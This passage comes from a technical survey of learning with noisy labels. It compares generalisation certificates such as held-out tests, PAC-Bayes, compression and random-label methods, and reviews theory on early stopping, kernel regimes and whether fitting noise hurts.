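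Class-dependent noise is harder because it can lead every candidate to the same wrong answer. In the earlier truck example, all learners that ignore the noise would call the blurred photographs cars, although most of those photographs show trucks. Because the learners would agree perfectly, comparing them would not reveal the error, and neither would testing them on held-out labels with the same noise.

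Underfitting causes a different failure. A learner too rigid to follow the data gives nearly the same answers whatever its training set, so its expressed information is low even if those answers are wrong. When Nikolaou expanded the pool to 19 candidates, including rigid ones, choosing by disagreement lost 7.5 points, while five-part cross-validation lost 2.0. Keeping only candidates that fitted the training labels reduced the 7.5 points to 4.6 but removed the best candidate in 85% of cases. With noisy labels, the best candidate usually did not interpolate.

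### One training run or several

Expressed information is a diagnostic for a training procedure, and measuring it takes at least two training runs. If there are two classes and the usual prediction is right everywhere, the expected excess risk is at most the rate at which two independently trained networks disagree. In the example with π = 5%, they would disagree on 9.5% of inputs, while the excess risk is 3%. But the disagreement rate cannot be used to tell whether the usual prediction is right, and if each network is trained on half of the data, the result describes the procedure at only half the available sample size.

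Nikolaou also proves a bound for a single trained network. For two classes, with probability at least 1−δ, the network's excess risk is at most a modal-bias term plus the average of m(x)V(x)/(2δ). In the same example with δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 172%, so the bound is vacuous. Even a smaller value could not certify the network from one run, because estimating V requires retraining and the modal bias depends on the best predictions, which are unknown.

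For some simpler methods, one training run is enough to measure the effect of the labels. In minimum-norm regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. We can therefore use the fitted model to calculate how much its predictions would vary if the label noise were drawn again. Nikolaou suggests approximating such weights for deep networks, but has not tested the idea or proved the corresponding bound. The selection experiments also did not include large networks.

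## Guarantees computed for a particular trained network

Anyone relying on a single trained network needs an upper bound on that network's clean error, which retraining experiments do not provide. The simplest way to get this bound is to test the network on held-out examples, even if their labels are noisy.

### Testing on held-out noisy labels

Suppose a laboratory holds out 10,000 two-class examples whose labels have symmetric noise at a known rate ρ = 0.2. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). At 95% confidence, the noisy error is then within √(ln 40/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, of the measured error rate. Dividing this margin by 1−2ρ = 0.6 gives a margin of 2.3 points for the clean error. In general, n noisy labels are as informative as (1−2ρ)²n correct ones, which is 3,600 here and would be 400 at ρ = 0.4.

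Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly looser limit than necessary when the error rate is far from 50%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses an exact alternative, the largest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes or fewer would occur with probability at least δ. For 2,300 mistakes in 10,000, this lowers the one-sided limit on the noisy error from 24.2% to 23.7%, and the limit on the clean error from 7.0% to 6.2%.

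If the noise is symmetric but ρ is unknown, a safe certificate uses the lowest plausible value, because a lower ρ implies a higher clean error when the noisy error is below 50%. Setting ρ = 0 gives a limit of about 24%. Experts could check 1,000 of the labels to estimate ρ, but the estimate's margin of 4.3 points would become about 6 points in the clean error. Testing the network on those 1,000 corrected labels would be better, because the margin on the clean error would be 4.3 points.

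If the noise depends on the input, even an exact value of ρ leaves a wide range of possible clean errors. A wrong prediction either disagrees with the noisy label or matches a noisy label that is itself wrong. The clean error is therefore at most the noisy error plus the share of wrong labels, and by a similar argument at least the difference between them. If the noisy error is 23% and 20% of labels are wrong, the clean error could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not narrow this range.

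The certificate also assumes that nobody used the held-out set to choose the network. A team that picks the best of 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 labels has to divide δ among them, which raises the margin on the clean error from 2.3 to 3.8 points. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) point out in *RATT* that using the same held-out set repeatedly weakens the guarantee, although studies of large benchmarks have found surprisingly little harm from this.

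A held-out test still does not explain the network's accuracy, since a lookup table with the same answers would get the same certificate.

### The terms of a PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds use the training data and take some account of how training changed the network. They apply to a randomised network, which draws its weights from a probability distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Training chooses Q, but the analyst must fix a second distribution P, called the prior, without using the data that enter the bound. With probability at least 1−δ, every choice of Q satisfies

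average noisy error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over the same draws. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are unlikely under P. If P and Q are Gaussian with the same spread s in every weight and centres w₀ and w, it equals ‖w−w₀‖²/(2s²). A larger spread lowers the divergence but disturbs the weights more, so it helps only if the network still fits the data after the disturbance. The last term, ln(2√n/δ), is only about 9 for 50,000 examples.

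The network has to be randomised because a single exact weight vector has probability zero under a Gaussian prior, which would make the divergence infinite. If there are only countably many classifiers, Q can put all its probability on a single classifier h, and the divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), as in the compression bound.

With 50,000 examples, a training error of 3% and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the bound is about 25%. Most current work uses a sharper version, which replaces the square root with the largest error rate p satisfying

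q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where q is the average training error. In the same example it gives about 17%.

Fitting wrong labels makes the divergence large. Its average over training sets is at least the information that the weights contain about the training set. For an interpolator trained on 50,000 examples at ρ = 0.2, that information is at least about 25,000 nats. Even the sharper version of the bound then typically cannot guarantee a noisy error below 39% or a clean error below 32%, the same limits as for compression.

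### Early and recent PAC-Bayes certificates

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks...*, showed that such bounds could be informative for overparameterised networks. They grouped the MNIST digits into two classes, trained small networks on them, and then adjusted the centre and spread of Q to minimise the bound. The bounds were between about 16% and 22%, while the randomised networks' measured errors were about 3%. When they repeated the procedure with random labels, the bound exceeded 100% and was therefore vacuous, so it correctly gave no guarantee that the network would generalise.

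Some of the looseness comes from measuring distance between weights when only the resulting function matters. Multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by ten and dividing those out of it by ten leaves the output of a standard ReLU network unchanged but can greatly increase the divergence. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling that minimises the divergence. For networks trained on the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels, this typically reduced the divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, making some vacuous bounds informative. Rescaling cannot remove the divergence needed to store wrong labels, because the rescaled network still fits them.

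*NCSAM* (Xu, Deng and Pang, 2026) adapts a PAC-Bayes bound to noisy labels. If a fraction α of the labels is wrong, the training loss is at least 1−α times the loss on the correctly labelled examples. The paper therefore divides the worst training loss near the trained weights by 1−α. This is loose for a network that has not fitted the wrong labels. At α = 0.2, a network that predicts every true class has a training error of 20%. Dividing by 1−α raises this to 25%, although the network's error on the correctly labelled examples is zero.

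Their proof also assumes that the correctly labelled examples are a fair sample of the clean data, which is false if annotators err mostly on hard inputs. The complexity term grows with the number of parameters. With ten million parameters and 40,000 correct labels, it is about 8, or 800%, before multiplying by a logarithmic factor that is usually above 1. The bound helped motivate their training method, which they tested on noisy labels, but it gives no useful guarantee for a network of that size.

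### Estimating the divergence from noisier training

In *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) use training errors to obtain the divergence. They study Langevin training, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Under suitable conditions, this training approximately samples from the Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of weights w is proportional to P(w) exp(−β × training loss). A larger β means less injected noise and a closer fit to the training data.

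For the Gibbs distribution, the average training loss falls as β rises from zero to its final value. The divergence from the prior is exactly the area between this loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Networks usually fit true labels even at small β, when training is very noisy, so the curve drops early and the area is small. They fit random labels only when β is large, which makes the area larger.

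For example, suppose the loss on 8,000 examples falls in a straight line from 0.5 to zero, reaching zero at β = 1,000 with true labels and at β = 16,000 with random labels. The areas under these lines are 250 and 4,000. For weights with zero training loss, the bound at 95% confidence is 2(area + 8.2)/8,000, which is 6% for the true labels and 100% for the random ones, although both networks fit their training labels perfectly.

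Practical training only approximates the Gibbs distribution, and rigorously accounting for the difference would require step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ even for the smallest network tested. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the result. They train a second network on random labels, where the true error must be 50% with two classes, and find the smallest factor by which they can multiply its area and still get a bound of at least 50%. They then multiply the area for the true labels by the same factor. In one experiment with 8,000 examples, the factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10.

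The calibrated bounds were close to the measured errors for true labels. For random labels they stayed above 50%, as the calibration guarantees, while the training error fell to about 10%. The bound for true labels depends on the unproved assumption that the approximation distorts both areas in the same proportion. On MNIST with all ten classes, Maurer and colleagues report a bound of 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. The best earlier PAC-Bayes certificate they list for that architecture, with a prior fixed before seeing any data, was 21.7%.

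### Compression and surrogate networks

Compressing the training set gives another kind of certificate. If a procedure can rebuild a network from k of its n training examples, the other n−k serve as a test set. The margin must allow for the number of ways of choosing the k examples, and is roughly

√( ln(n choose k) / (2(n−k)) ).

For an interpolator, the chosen set must normally include nearly all the wrongly labelled examples, because their labels can't be inferred from the rest. With 50,000 examples and a fifth of the labels flipped (ρ = 0.2), k is about 10,000 and the margin is about 56 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous for two classes.

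Bazinet and colleagues avoid compressing the network they want to certify. They train a surrogate that is easier to certify, then count how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled inputs that the original network did not train on. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + disagreement rate.

The table gives their limits on the original network's error at 99% confidence, using standard labels.

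| How they certified the surrogate | MNIST (test error 0.5%) | CIFAR-10 (test error 5.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressing the weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Compressing the training set | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The best result in each column comes from an ordinary held-out test. The weight-compression and PAC-Bayes certificates also depend on something close to a held-out test. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed surrogate on half of the training data. The part they then compressed took up only about 30 bytes and improved the network little, if at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogate moved only 1.6 nats from a prior trained on 60% or 70% of the data. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes this approach on CIFAR-10 as equivalent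 to splitting the data into training and test sets, but more complicated.

Surrogates are nevertheless promising for noisy labels, because measuring disagreement requires no labels. The network described earlier, which compresses to 1,000 bits, has a training error of 23% at ρ = 0.2 and a certified clean error of 19%. If an interpolating network disagrees with it on 10% of 10,000 new inputs, the interpolator's clean error is at most about 30%, which is lower than the 32% that its own stored labels would allow. Adding the disagreement to the limit on noisy error before correcting for noise would give a weaker limit of 36%.

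*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports a certificate of 30% for a large ImageNet network with a validation error of 20%, without a surrogate. Its computable formula adds to the training error a margin that depends on how the examples are spread over regions of the input space, but not on the network. A lookup table that memorised random labels would have zero training error and receive the same margin. No small margin of this kind can therefore be valid for every network trained on the data, so the formula cannot certify a network that may have fitted wrong labels. Bazinet and colleagues also found the approach nearly uninformative on smaller data sets, with error limits of 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives an error of 90%.

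### Adding random labels on purpose

Garg and colleagues use label noise to produce a certificate. They start with n labelled examples from two classes and m further inputs without labels, where m is less than n. They give each unlabelled input a random label, train on everything together, and record the error a on the original examples and r on the randomly labelled ones. With probability at least 1−δ,

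clean error ≤ a + 1 − 2r + (√2·r + 2 + m/(2n)) √(ln(4/δ)/m).

With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct, so 2r is approximately the error on the correct labels plus the error on the wrong ones. The correctly labelled half resembles the original training set, so its error is about a, and the error on the wrong labels is about 2r − a. An error on a wrong label is a prediction of the true class, so the network's accuracy on the mislabelled examples is also about 2r − a. Training should make the network agree with those wrong labels at least as often as it would agree with wrong labels on new inputs. Its accuracy on new inputs is therefore at least about 2r − a, and its clean error is at most about a + 1 − 2r.

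Suppose a network is trained on 40,000 labelled examples and 8,000 randomly labelled ones, and has an error of 3% on the first set and 49% on the second. With δ = 0.05, the main part of the bound is 0.03 + 1 − 0.98 = 0.05, or 5%, and the sampling term adds 6.5 points, so the clean error is at most 11.5%. If the network instead memorises every label, both training errors are zero and the bound is 105%, which is vacuous however accurate the network is on new inputs. The method is therefore useful only if early stopping or regularisation prevents the network from fitting the random labels.

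The inequality also holds when the original labels are noisy, as long as the added labels are still random, but it then bounds the error on noisy labels. If the network has a training error of 23% at ρ = 0.2, and the other figures are the same as in the first case, its error is at most 31.5% on noisy labels and at most about 19% on clean labels.

Garg and colleagues prove the inequality for a learner that makes the fewest possible training mistakes, with or without a penalty fixed in advance. They prove a similar one, with an extra term, for linear models trained by gradient descent, if removing one example changes the predictions little on average. This extends to very wide networks that behave like linear models during training. For other deep networks, they assume the key step, which is that the error on the wrong training labels is no higher than on new wrong labels, apart from a small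 sampling term. A network that recognised the true class of every training input but guessed on new ones would violate this assumption. For such a network, a would be near 0 and r near 50%, but the clean error would be 50%.

The bound held in all the experiments. The next table converts the reported accuracies to error rates for ten-class problems, with one randomly labelled example for every five clean training examples. The bound's main term excludes the allowance for sampling error, which was 30.7 percentage points at 90% confidence.

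| Data and network | Test error | Main term | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.6% | 6.9% | 37.6% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 45.8% | 51.6% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 11.1% | 23.6% | 54.3% |

The main term follows the test error fairly closely, but only the full bound is a guarantee. The random labels also reduce accuracy somewhat. Without them, the best test error for the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 7.7%. If correct labels are available for the extra inputs, an ordinary held-out test gives a much smaller margin, and Garg and colleagues do not propose their method as a general replacement for held-out testing.

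### Bounds that follow the gap without being small

Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, bound the generalisation gap of Langevin training by tracking how information about the training examples enters the weights. They divide the n training examples into fixed batches of b. At step t, training moves the weights by η_t times the gradient on one batch and adds Gaussian noise of variance 2η_t/β_t to each weight. The noise partly hides how the choice of examples affected the step.

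Let V_t be the variance of the batch gradient over fresh draws of the batch, with the current weights held fixed. The weights then gain at most about β_tη_tV_t/4 nats about the batch in that step. Adding up the steps and applying a batch-by-batch version of the mutual-information bound gives

expected gap ≤ (√(2b)·σ/2n) × Σ over batches of √( Σ β_tη_tV_t ),

where the inner sum covers the steps that use the batch and σ describes the spread of the loss, as before. Wrong labels tend to increase the bound because their gradients conflict with those of similar, correctly labelled examples, and the conflict lasts until the network has fitted them.

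Wang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 examples each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They corrupted 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the training labels and trained the network until it fitted all of them. By the end of training, both the measured gap and the bound were larger at higher corruption levels on all three data sets. The gap and the bound levelled off together as training converged, because the gradients varied little by then.

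The bound's values are far too large to certify anything. In a separate experiment on network width, Wang and colleagues multiplied the bound by between 0.0007 and 0.0009 to plot it beside the gap, so it was more than a thousand times too large. Like the gap, it still decreased as the networks got wider. Across 27 MNIST networks that differed in learning rate, width and depth, its rank correlation with the gap was 0.50. Ignoring ties, it therefore put about three-quarters of the pairs of networks in the right order. An earlier bound of the same type had a correlation of 0.25.

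A bound of this kind may help compare training settings, but rescaling it to match measured generalisation gaps makes it a forecast based on held-out tests of similar networks. Maurer and colleagues' calibration needs no such tests, because the error on random labels is known in advance. However, their scaling factor comes from a network trained entirely on random labels, and they do not prove that it is right for a network trained with 25% or 50% of its labels wrong.

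## Proofs and exact models of training that stops before the noise is fitted

A network is much easier to certify if it has not fitted its wrong labels, and early stopping is the usual way to prevent it from doing so. In experiments, Arpit and colleagues saw networks fit most correct labels before the wrong ones. For very wide networks, this order follows from a short calculation.

### Why scattered errors are slow to fit

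Let f(θ, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, and θ₀ its initial weights. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to change the output, so throughout training

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. The network then acts as a linear model with fixed features φ(x). This is the kernel regime. The kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) gives the effect that a training step on x has on the output at x′, so it works as a measure of similarity.

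Suppose the loss is the squared error and the output starts at zero. Write u for the list of outputs on the n training inputs, y for the list of labels and K for the n × n matrix of kernel values. A small gradient step changes the weights by a sum of terms (yᵢ − uᵢ)φ(xᵢ), so the outputs follow

du/dt = K(y − u).

An eigenvector of K is a pattern across the training examples that K only multiplies by a number s, its eigenvalue. Training fits the part of y along each eigenvector independently of the rest, and by time t it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of it. The eigenvalue is large for patterns shared by many similar inputs and small for patterns that give different labels to nearly identical inputs.

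For example, take ten photographs of one kind of dog, all with true label +1, of which annotators have labelled two −1. Let the kernel be 1 between a photograph and itself and 0.9 between any two different ones. K then has only two distinct eigenvalues. The pattern that is the same on all ten photographs has eigenvalue 9.1, and every pattern that sums to zero has eigenvalue 0.1. The labels average 0.6, so they split into 0.6 everywhere plus deviations of +0.4 on the correct labels and −1.6 on the wrong ones. The output on a wrongly labelled photograph is therefore

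0.6(1 − e^(−9.1t)) − 1.6(1 − e^(−0.1t)).

At t = 0.5 the output is 0.52 on the two mislabelled photographs and 0.61 on the other eight, so the network assigns all ten to their true class. The output on the mislabelled photographs turns negative only at t = 4.7. The weights also travel much further to fit them, covering a distance of 0.7 by t = 0.5 and 8.0 by the end of training.

The kernel regime explains why wrong labels are slow to fit, but whether fitting them does damage depends on how closely a new photograph resembles an individual mislabelled one. A new photograph with similarity 0.9 to all ten gets an output of 0.59 both at t = 0.5 and at the end of training. For one with similarity 0.99 to a mislabelled photograph and 0.9 to the rest, the output falls from 0.52 at t = 0.5 to −0.84 at the end.

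### A guarantee for clustered data

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) formalises this mechanism as a theorem. It assumes that the inputs have length 1 and lie in K clusters of radius ε₀. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. In each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the labels may be wrong, in any pattern. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and gradient descent on the squared error trains only that layer.

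The theorem requires ρ ≤ δ/8 and a cluster radius of at most a constant times δλ²/K², where λ measures how well the network's kernel distinguishes the cluster centres. If the network is wide enough, after a certain number of steps it assigns the true class to every input within ε₀ of a centre, including the mislabelled training inputs. When the centres point in random directions and do not outnumber the input dimensions, λ is roughly constant. The required width then grows like K² and the number of steps stays bounded, however many training examples there are.

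As in the dog photograph example, the proof relies on training fitting the correct labels faster than the errors. The matrix of gradients φ(xᵢ) has about K large directions, one for each cluster. Scattered errors lie almost entirely in the remaining small directions, so training fits them slowly. Li and colleagues also prove that a network must move far from its initial weights to fit the errors.

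With two classes labelled +1 and −1, δ is 2 and the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in every cluster. The limit is much lower with more classes, because the network has a single output and all the class values must fit between −1 and 1. Ten evenly spaced classes give δ = 2/9 and a limit of 2.8%. The clusters must also be very tight. With 100 clusters and two classes, the radius can be at most a small constant times 1/5,000, and photographs of one class are not that similar to each other.

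Generalisation is also easy in this model, since every new input lies next to many training inputs of its own class, most of them correctly labelled. A majority vote within each cluster would do as well. The theorem adds a proof that gradient descent on an overparameterised network learns these majority labels before it fits the wrong ones. It does not cover annotators who mislabel most of one kind of input, and its stopping time depends on quantities that a practitioner would not know.

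### A penalty instead of a stopping time

Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, give two methods that avoid the need to choose when to stop training. One adds the penalty (λ²/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, which grows as the weights move away from their initial values θ₀. Here λ is a setting that the user chooses. The other gives each training example its own trainable number bᵢ and trains the sum f(θ, xᵢ) + λbᵢ to match the label. After training, the user discards the bᵢ, which have absorbed much of the noise.

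In the kernel regime the two methods produce the same predictor, kernel ridge regression. It fits a fraction s/(s + λ²) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. In the dog example with λ = 1, it fits 90% of the shared pattern and 9% of the deviations. The output on a mislabelled photograph settles at about 0.40, so it stays on the correct side however long training continues.

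For two classes and symmetric noise, Hu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ the clean error is at most

((λ + O(1))/2) √(A/n) + (1/(1−2ρ)) · O( √ρ/λ + √(ln(n/(δλ))/n) ),

where A = yᵀK⁻¹y and y holds the true labels of the training inputs. A is small when the true labels follow patterns with large eigenvalues. For the ten dogs it is 1.1, and it would be 64 if the noisy labels took the place of the true ones. This difference is why the bound can stay small when labels are wrong, whereas a bound based on the distance to an interpolating network cannot.

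A larger λ suppresses more noise, which shrinks √ρ/λ, but it also suppresses more of the true pattern, which increases the first term. If A stays bounded as data accumulate, the best λ is proportional to n^(1/4) and the bound falls like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Nobody can compute the bound for a real data set, because A depends on the unknown true labels and the O terms hide constants. It is useful as an explanation of the result because it limits clean error directly, does not grow with the size of the network and applies to networks of any depth in the kernel regime. A version for more than two classes also covers class-dependent noise, provided examples of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one.

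Hu and colleagues also used the auxiliary numbers to train ResNet-34, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was 88.9% at the end of training, against 85.9% for ordinary training stopped at its best point on validation data. With 60% of the labels wrong, the figures were 83.9% and 78.7%. They note that this network probably does not operate in the kernel regime, so their theorem does not explain its accuracy.

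### Adversarial noise

The limit for each cluster rules out an adversary who concentrates all the wrong labels on one kind of input. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, allow such an adversary and do not need the kernel regime. Their network has one hidden layer of any width and can start from any weights. Its units are leaky ReLUs, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small slope. Training updates only the hidden layer and uses each example once.

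The guarantee compares the network with the best linear classifier, whose error on the noisy labels (its noisy error) is called OPT. If a linear boundary separates the true classes and an adversary flips a fraction ρ of the labels, OPT is at most ρ. For Gaussian inputs, and others that are not concentrated near any linear boundary, some network produced during training has an expected noisy error of order √OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. If every input lies at least a distance γ₀ from the best boundary, the expected noisy error is of order OPT/γ₀. The error on the true labels exceeds the noisy error by at most ρ.

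The proof compares the length of the weight vector with its overlap with the weights of the best linear classifier. As long as the error is high, each step adds at least a fixed amount to the overlap on average. After T steps the overlap is therefore at least proportional to T, while the length grows only like √T. Since the overlap cannot exceed the length, the error must become low at some step.

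The square root comes from the accounting for helpful and harmful examples. Choose a distance γ. A correctly labelled example at least γ from the boundary is certain to add an amount proportional to γ to the overlap. A flipped example can subtract an amount proportional to its own distance, which is typically about 1, so it can cancel the certain gains from about 1/γ correct ones. Examples closer than γ give no certain gain, and they make up a share of the data proportional to γ. The error bound is therefore of order

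γ + OPT/γ,

which is smallest at γ = √OPT, where it equals 2√OPT. With OPT = 1%, that is already 20% before the constants. If no inputs lie within γ₀ of the boundary, setting γ = γ₀ removes the first term and leaves OPT/γ₀.

With the constants included, the bound is vacuous for any realistic amount of noise. For the slope of 0.1 that Frei and colleagues used in their experiments, the constant in front is 40. The bound for Gaussian inputs then falls below 50% only if OPT is less than about three in a million.

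The gap between √OPT and OPT is partly a matter of computing time. A learner with unlimited time could try all linear classifiers and, with enough data, come arbitrarily close to OPT. Frei and colleagues review what efficient methods can do. Amit Daniely proved in 2016, under a hardness assumption, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant multiple of OPT if nothing is assumed about the inputs. For Gaussian inputs and a wider family around them, Awasthi and colleagues published an efficient method in 2017 that reaches a constant multiple of OPT. For those inputs, the square root therefore reflects the ordinary training procedure, or only the proof, rather than a computational barrier. A single ReLU unit is a slightly richer model, and fitting it as well as possible in squared error is computationally intractable even with Gaussian inputs, although gradient descent can reach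 an error of order √OPT.

One experiment used two Gaussian clusters, with every label flipped in a strip along the boundary and 10% of the labels flipped elsewhere. The network's error was almost exactly OPT for values of OPT up to 30%, much better than the theorem guarantees. Its decision boundary was nearly straight, so it did not fit the flipped labels in the strip. A network with three hidden layers did fit them and had a lower error on the noisy labels. If the flipped labels in the strip were annotators' mistakes, the deeper network would do worse on clean labels.

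Using each example once also removes the main difficulty of overparameterised training. Each example is new to the network, so its mistakes on incoming examples directly measure its error on noisy labels, and it doesn't memorise wrong labels through repeated training on them. However, most training makes many passes through the same data.

### Learning features and then losing them

In the kernel regime the features never change, so it cannot show what fitting noise does to features that a network has learned. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a network with m hidden units,

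f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where each wᵢ has length 1 and both layers train. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. The label is a function of a single hidden direction in the input, plus random noise, so learning the features means turning the wᵢ towards that direction. The number of examples n grows in proportion to md, so a wider network also gets more data.

The network can fit noise only if its second-layer weights aᵢ become large. By an older theorem of Peter Bartlett, the network's ability to match random labels is at most of order a√(d/n), where a is the average size of the aᵢ. Since n is proportional to md, this bound is of order a/√m, and the network cannot fit noise of fixed strength until a reaches order √m. When the weights start at order 1, the analysis predicts three stages.

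| Training time | Second-layer weights | Errors and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a constant | order 1 | The hidden units find the direction, and training and test error fall together |
| Between a constant and m | growing, but far below √m | Training error falls slowly, and the gap grows but remains small |
| Around m and later | order √m | Training error goes to zero, test error rises and the hidden units lose the direction |

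In favourable cases the test error reaches the Bayes error in the first stage. By the end of the third stage, the component of each wᵢ along the hidden direction has shrunk to order 1/√m, and the test error matches that of a kernel method that does not learn the direction. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". Because the wᵢ have fixed length, turning them towards directions that fit the noise reduces their component along the hidden direction. If the aᵢ start at order √m instead, the network largely skips the feature-learning stage and its best test error is worse.

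Much of this has not been proved for the actual network. The error on one training example is a random function of the weights, and Montanari and Urbani replace it with a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. They study the resulting equations numerically and by approximations for large m. Simulations of real two-layer networks agree well with the predictions.

For the original network, they prove that the generalisation gap at time t is at most a constant times (1 + t)²/√m when the activation function is bounded and smooth enough. Overfitting therefore cannot begin before a time of order m^(1/4). They also prove that the network follows the simple equations of the first stage up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). For m = 10,000, and ignoring constants, these times are 10 and about 2, whereas overfitting is predicted to begin around 10,000. Neither result proves that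 the network unlearns features.

Montanari and Urbani conclude that training to interpolation is generally suboptimal and that it is best to stop at the end of the first stage. They also find that larger networks start to overfit later, but the amount of data grows with the network in their analysis, so this does not imply that widening a network delays overfitting on a fixed data set.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

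In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) report experiments in which this conclusion fails. Their training set has 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tracked the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of training automobiles whose random label differed from the network's prediction. That share reaches zero when the network has fitted all the noise.

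They compared convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, two deeper residual networks and a model with fixed random features. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training example and trained for 1,500 epochs on the squared error, without weight decay or altered copies of the images. In the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, the error on new cats and dogs fell and then rose as these models fitted the automobiles. In the larger, deeper networks, the rise almost disappeared, and the error was lowest after the networks had fitted every random label.

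The result held for other optimisers, batch sizes and training-set sizes, and with up to 80% random labels. It also held under a more typical training recipe with cross-entropy loss and randomly cropped and flipped images. In the control most relevant to ordinary label noise, images of cats and dogs, rather than automobiles, had the random labels. The deeper networks with at least 10 parameters per example again reached their lowest error after fitting all the random labels, although some then got visibly worse under the squared error.

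These experiments compare each network with its own earlier states. A flat error curve means that further training did no additional harm, but the same network might still have been more accurate if trained on correct labels. None of the networks reached zero squared error, which is a stricter condition than classifying every training example as labelled, so the error could still rise after 1,500 epochs.

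### A model in which interpolation is best

Earlier theory offered no example of this behaviour. In the analyses of shallow networks by Montanari and Urbani and by Han and colleagues (2025), fitting the noise eventually hurts. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found an example in the Rules-and-Facts model, which Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) introduced in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each training label follows a linear rule with probability 1−ε and is otherwise random. A random label is right half the time, so this is symmetric noise with ρ = ε/2.

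The learner is a kernel method, and the number of examples n and the number of input coordinates d grow in proportion. In high dimensions two random inputs are almost perpendicular, so the kernel between different inputs is nearly linear. Let μ₁² be the strength of this linear part and μ⋆² the extra similarity of an input to itself. Up to a constant that does not affect the errors, the kernel matrix is then

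K ≈ μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ⋆² I,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Farné and colleagues interpret the first part as capacity for learning the rule and the second as capacity for memorising exceptions.

A new input differs from every training input, so the second part does not contribute directly to its prediction. The kernel method that fits every label, including the noise, therefore makes the same predictions on new inputs as a linear model trained with a ridge penalty of b = μ⋆²/μ₁².

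The best value of this penalty is

b_c = π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1,

which depends on the share of random labels and not on the amount of data. The next table applies the two papers' formulas to ε = 0.1, or 5% wrong labels, with 2.2 examples per input coordinate. The erf and ReLU kernels are those of infinitely wide networks with random, fixed hidden layers and the activation function named.

| Kernel | b | Clean error after fitting every label | Effect of stopping earlier |
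|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 0.09 | 22.1% | lowers the error |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 21.2% | lowers the error |
| Critical kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | raises the error |
| Kernel with more self-similarity | 3.00 | 21.4% | raises the error |

When b is below b_c, the built-in penalty is too weak, and stopping early partly compensates. Above b_c, stopping early makes the predictor even more rigid, because the penalty is already too strong. At b = b_c, the predictor that fits every label has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. Farné and colleagues calculate that no method could get the error below 20.1% in this example.

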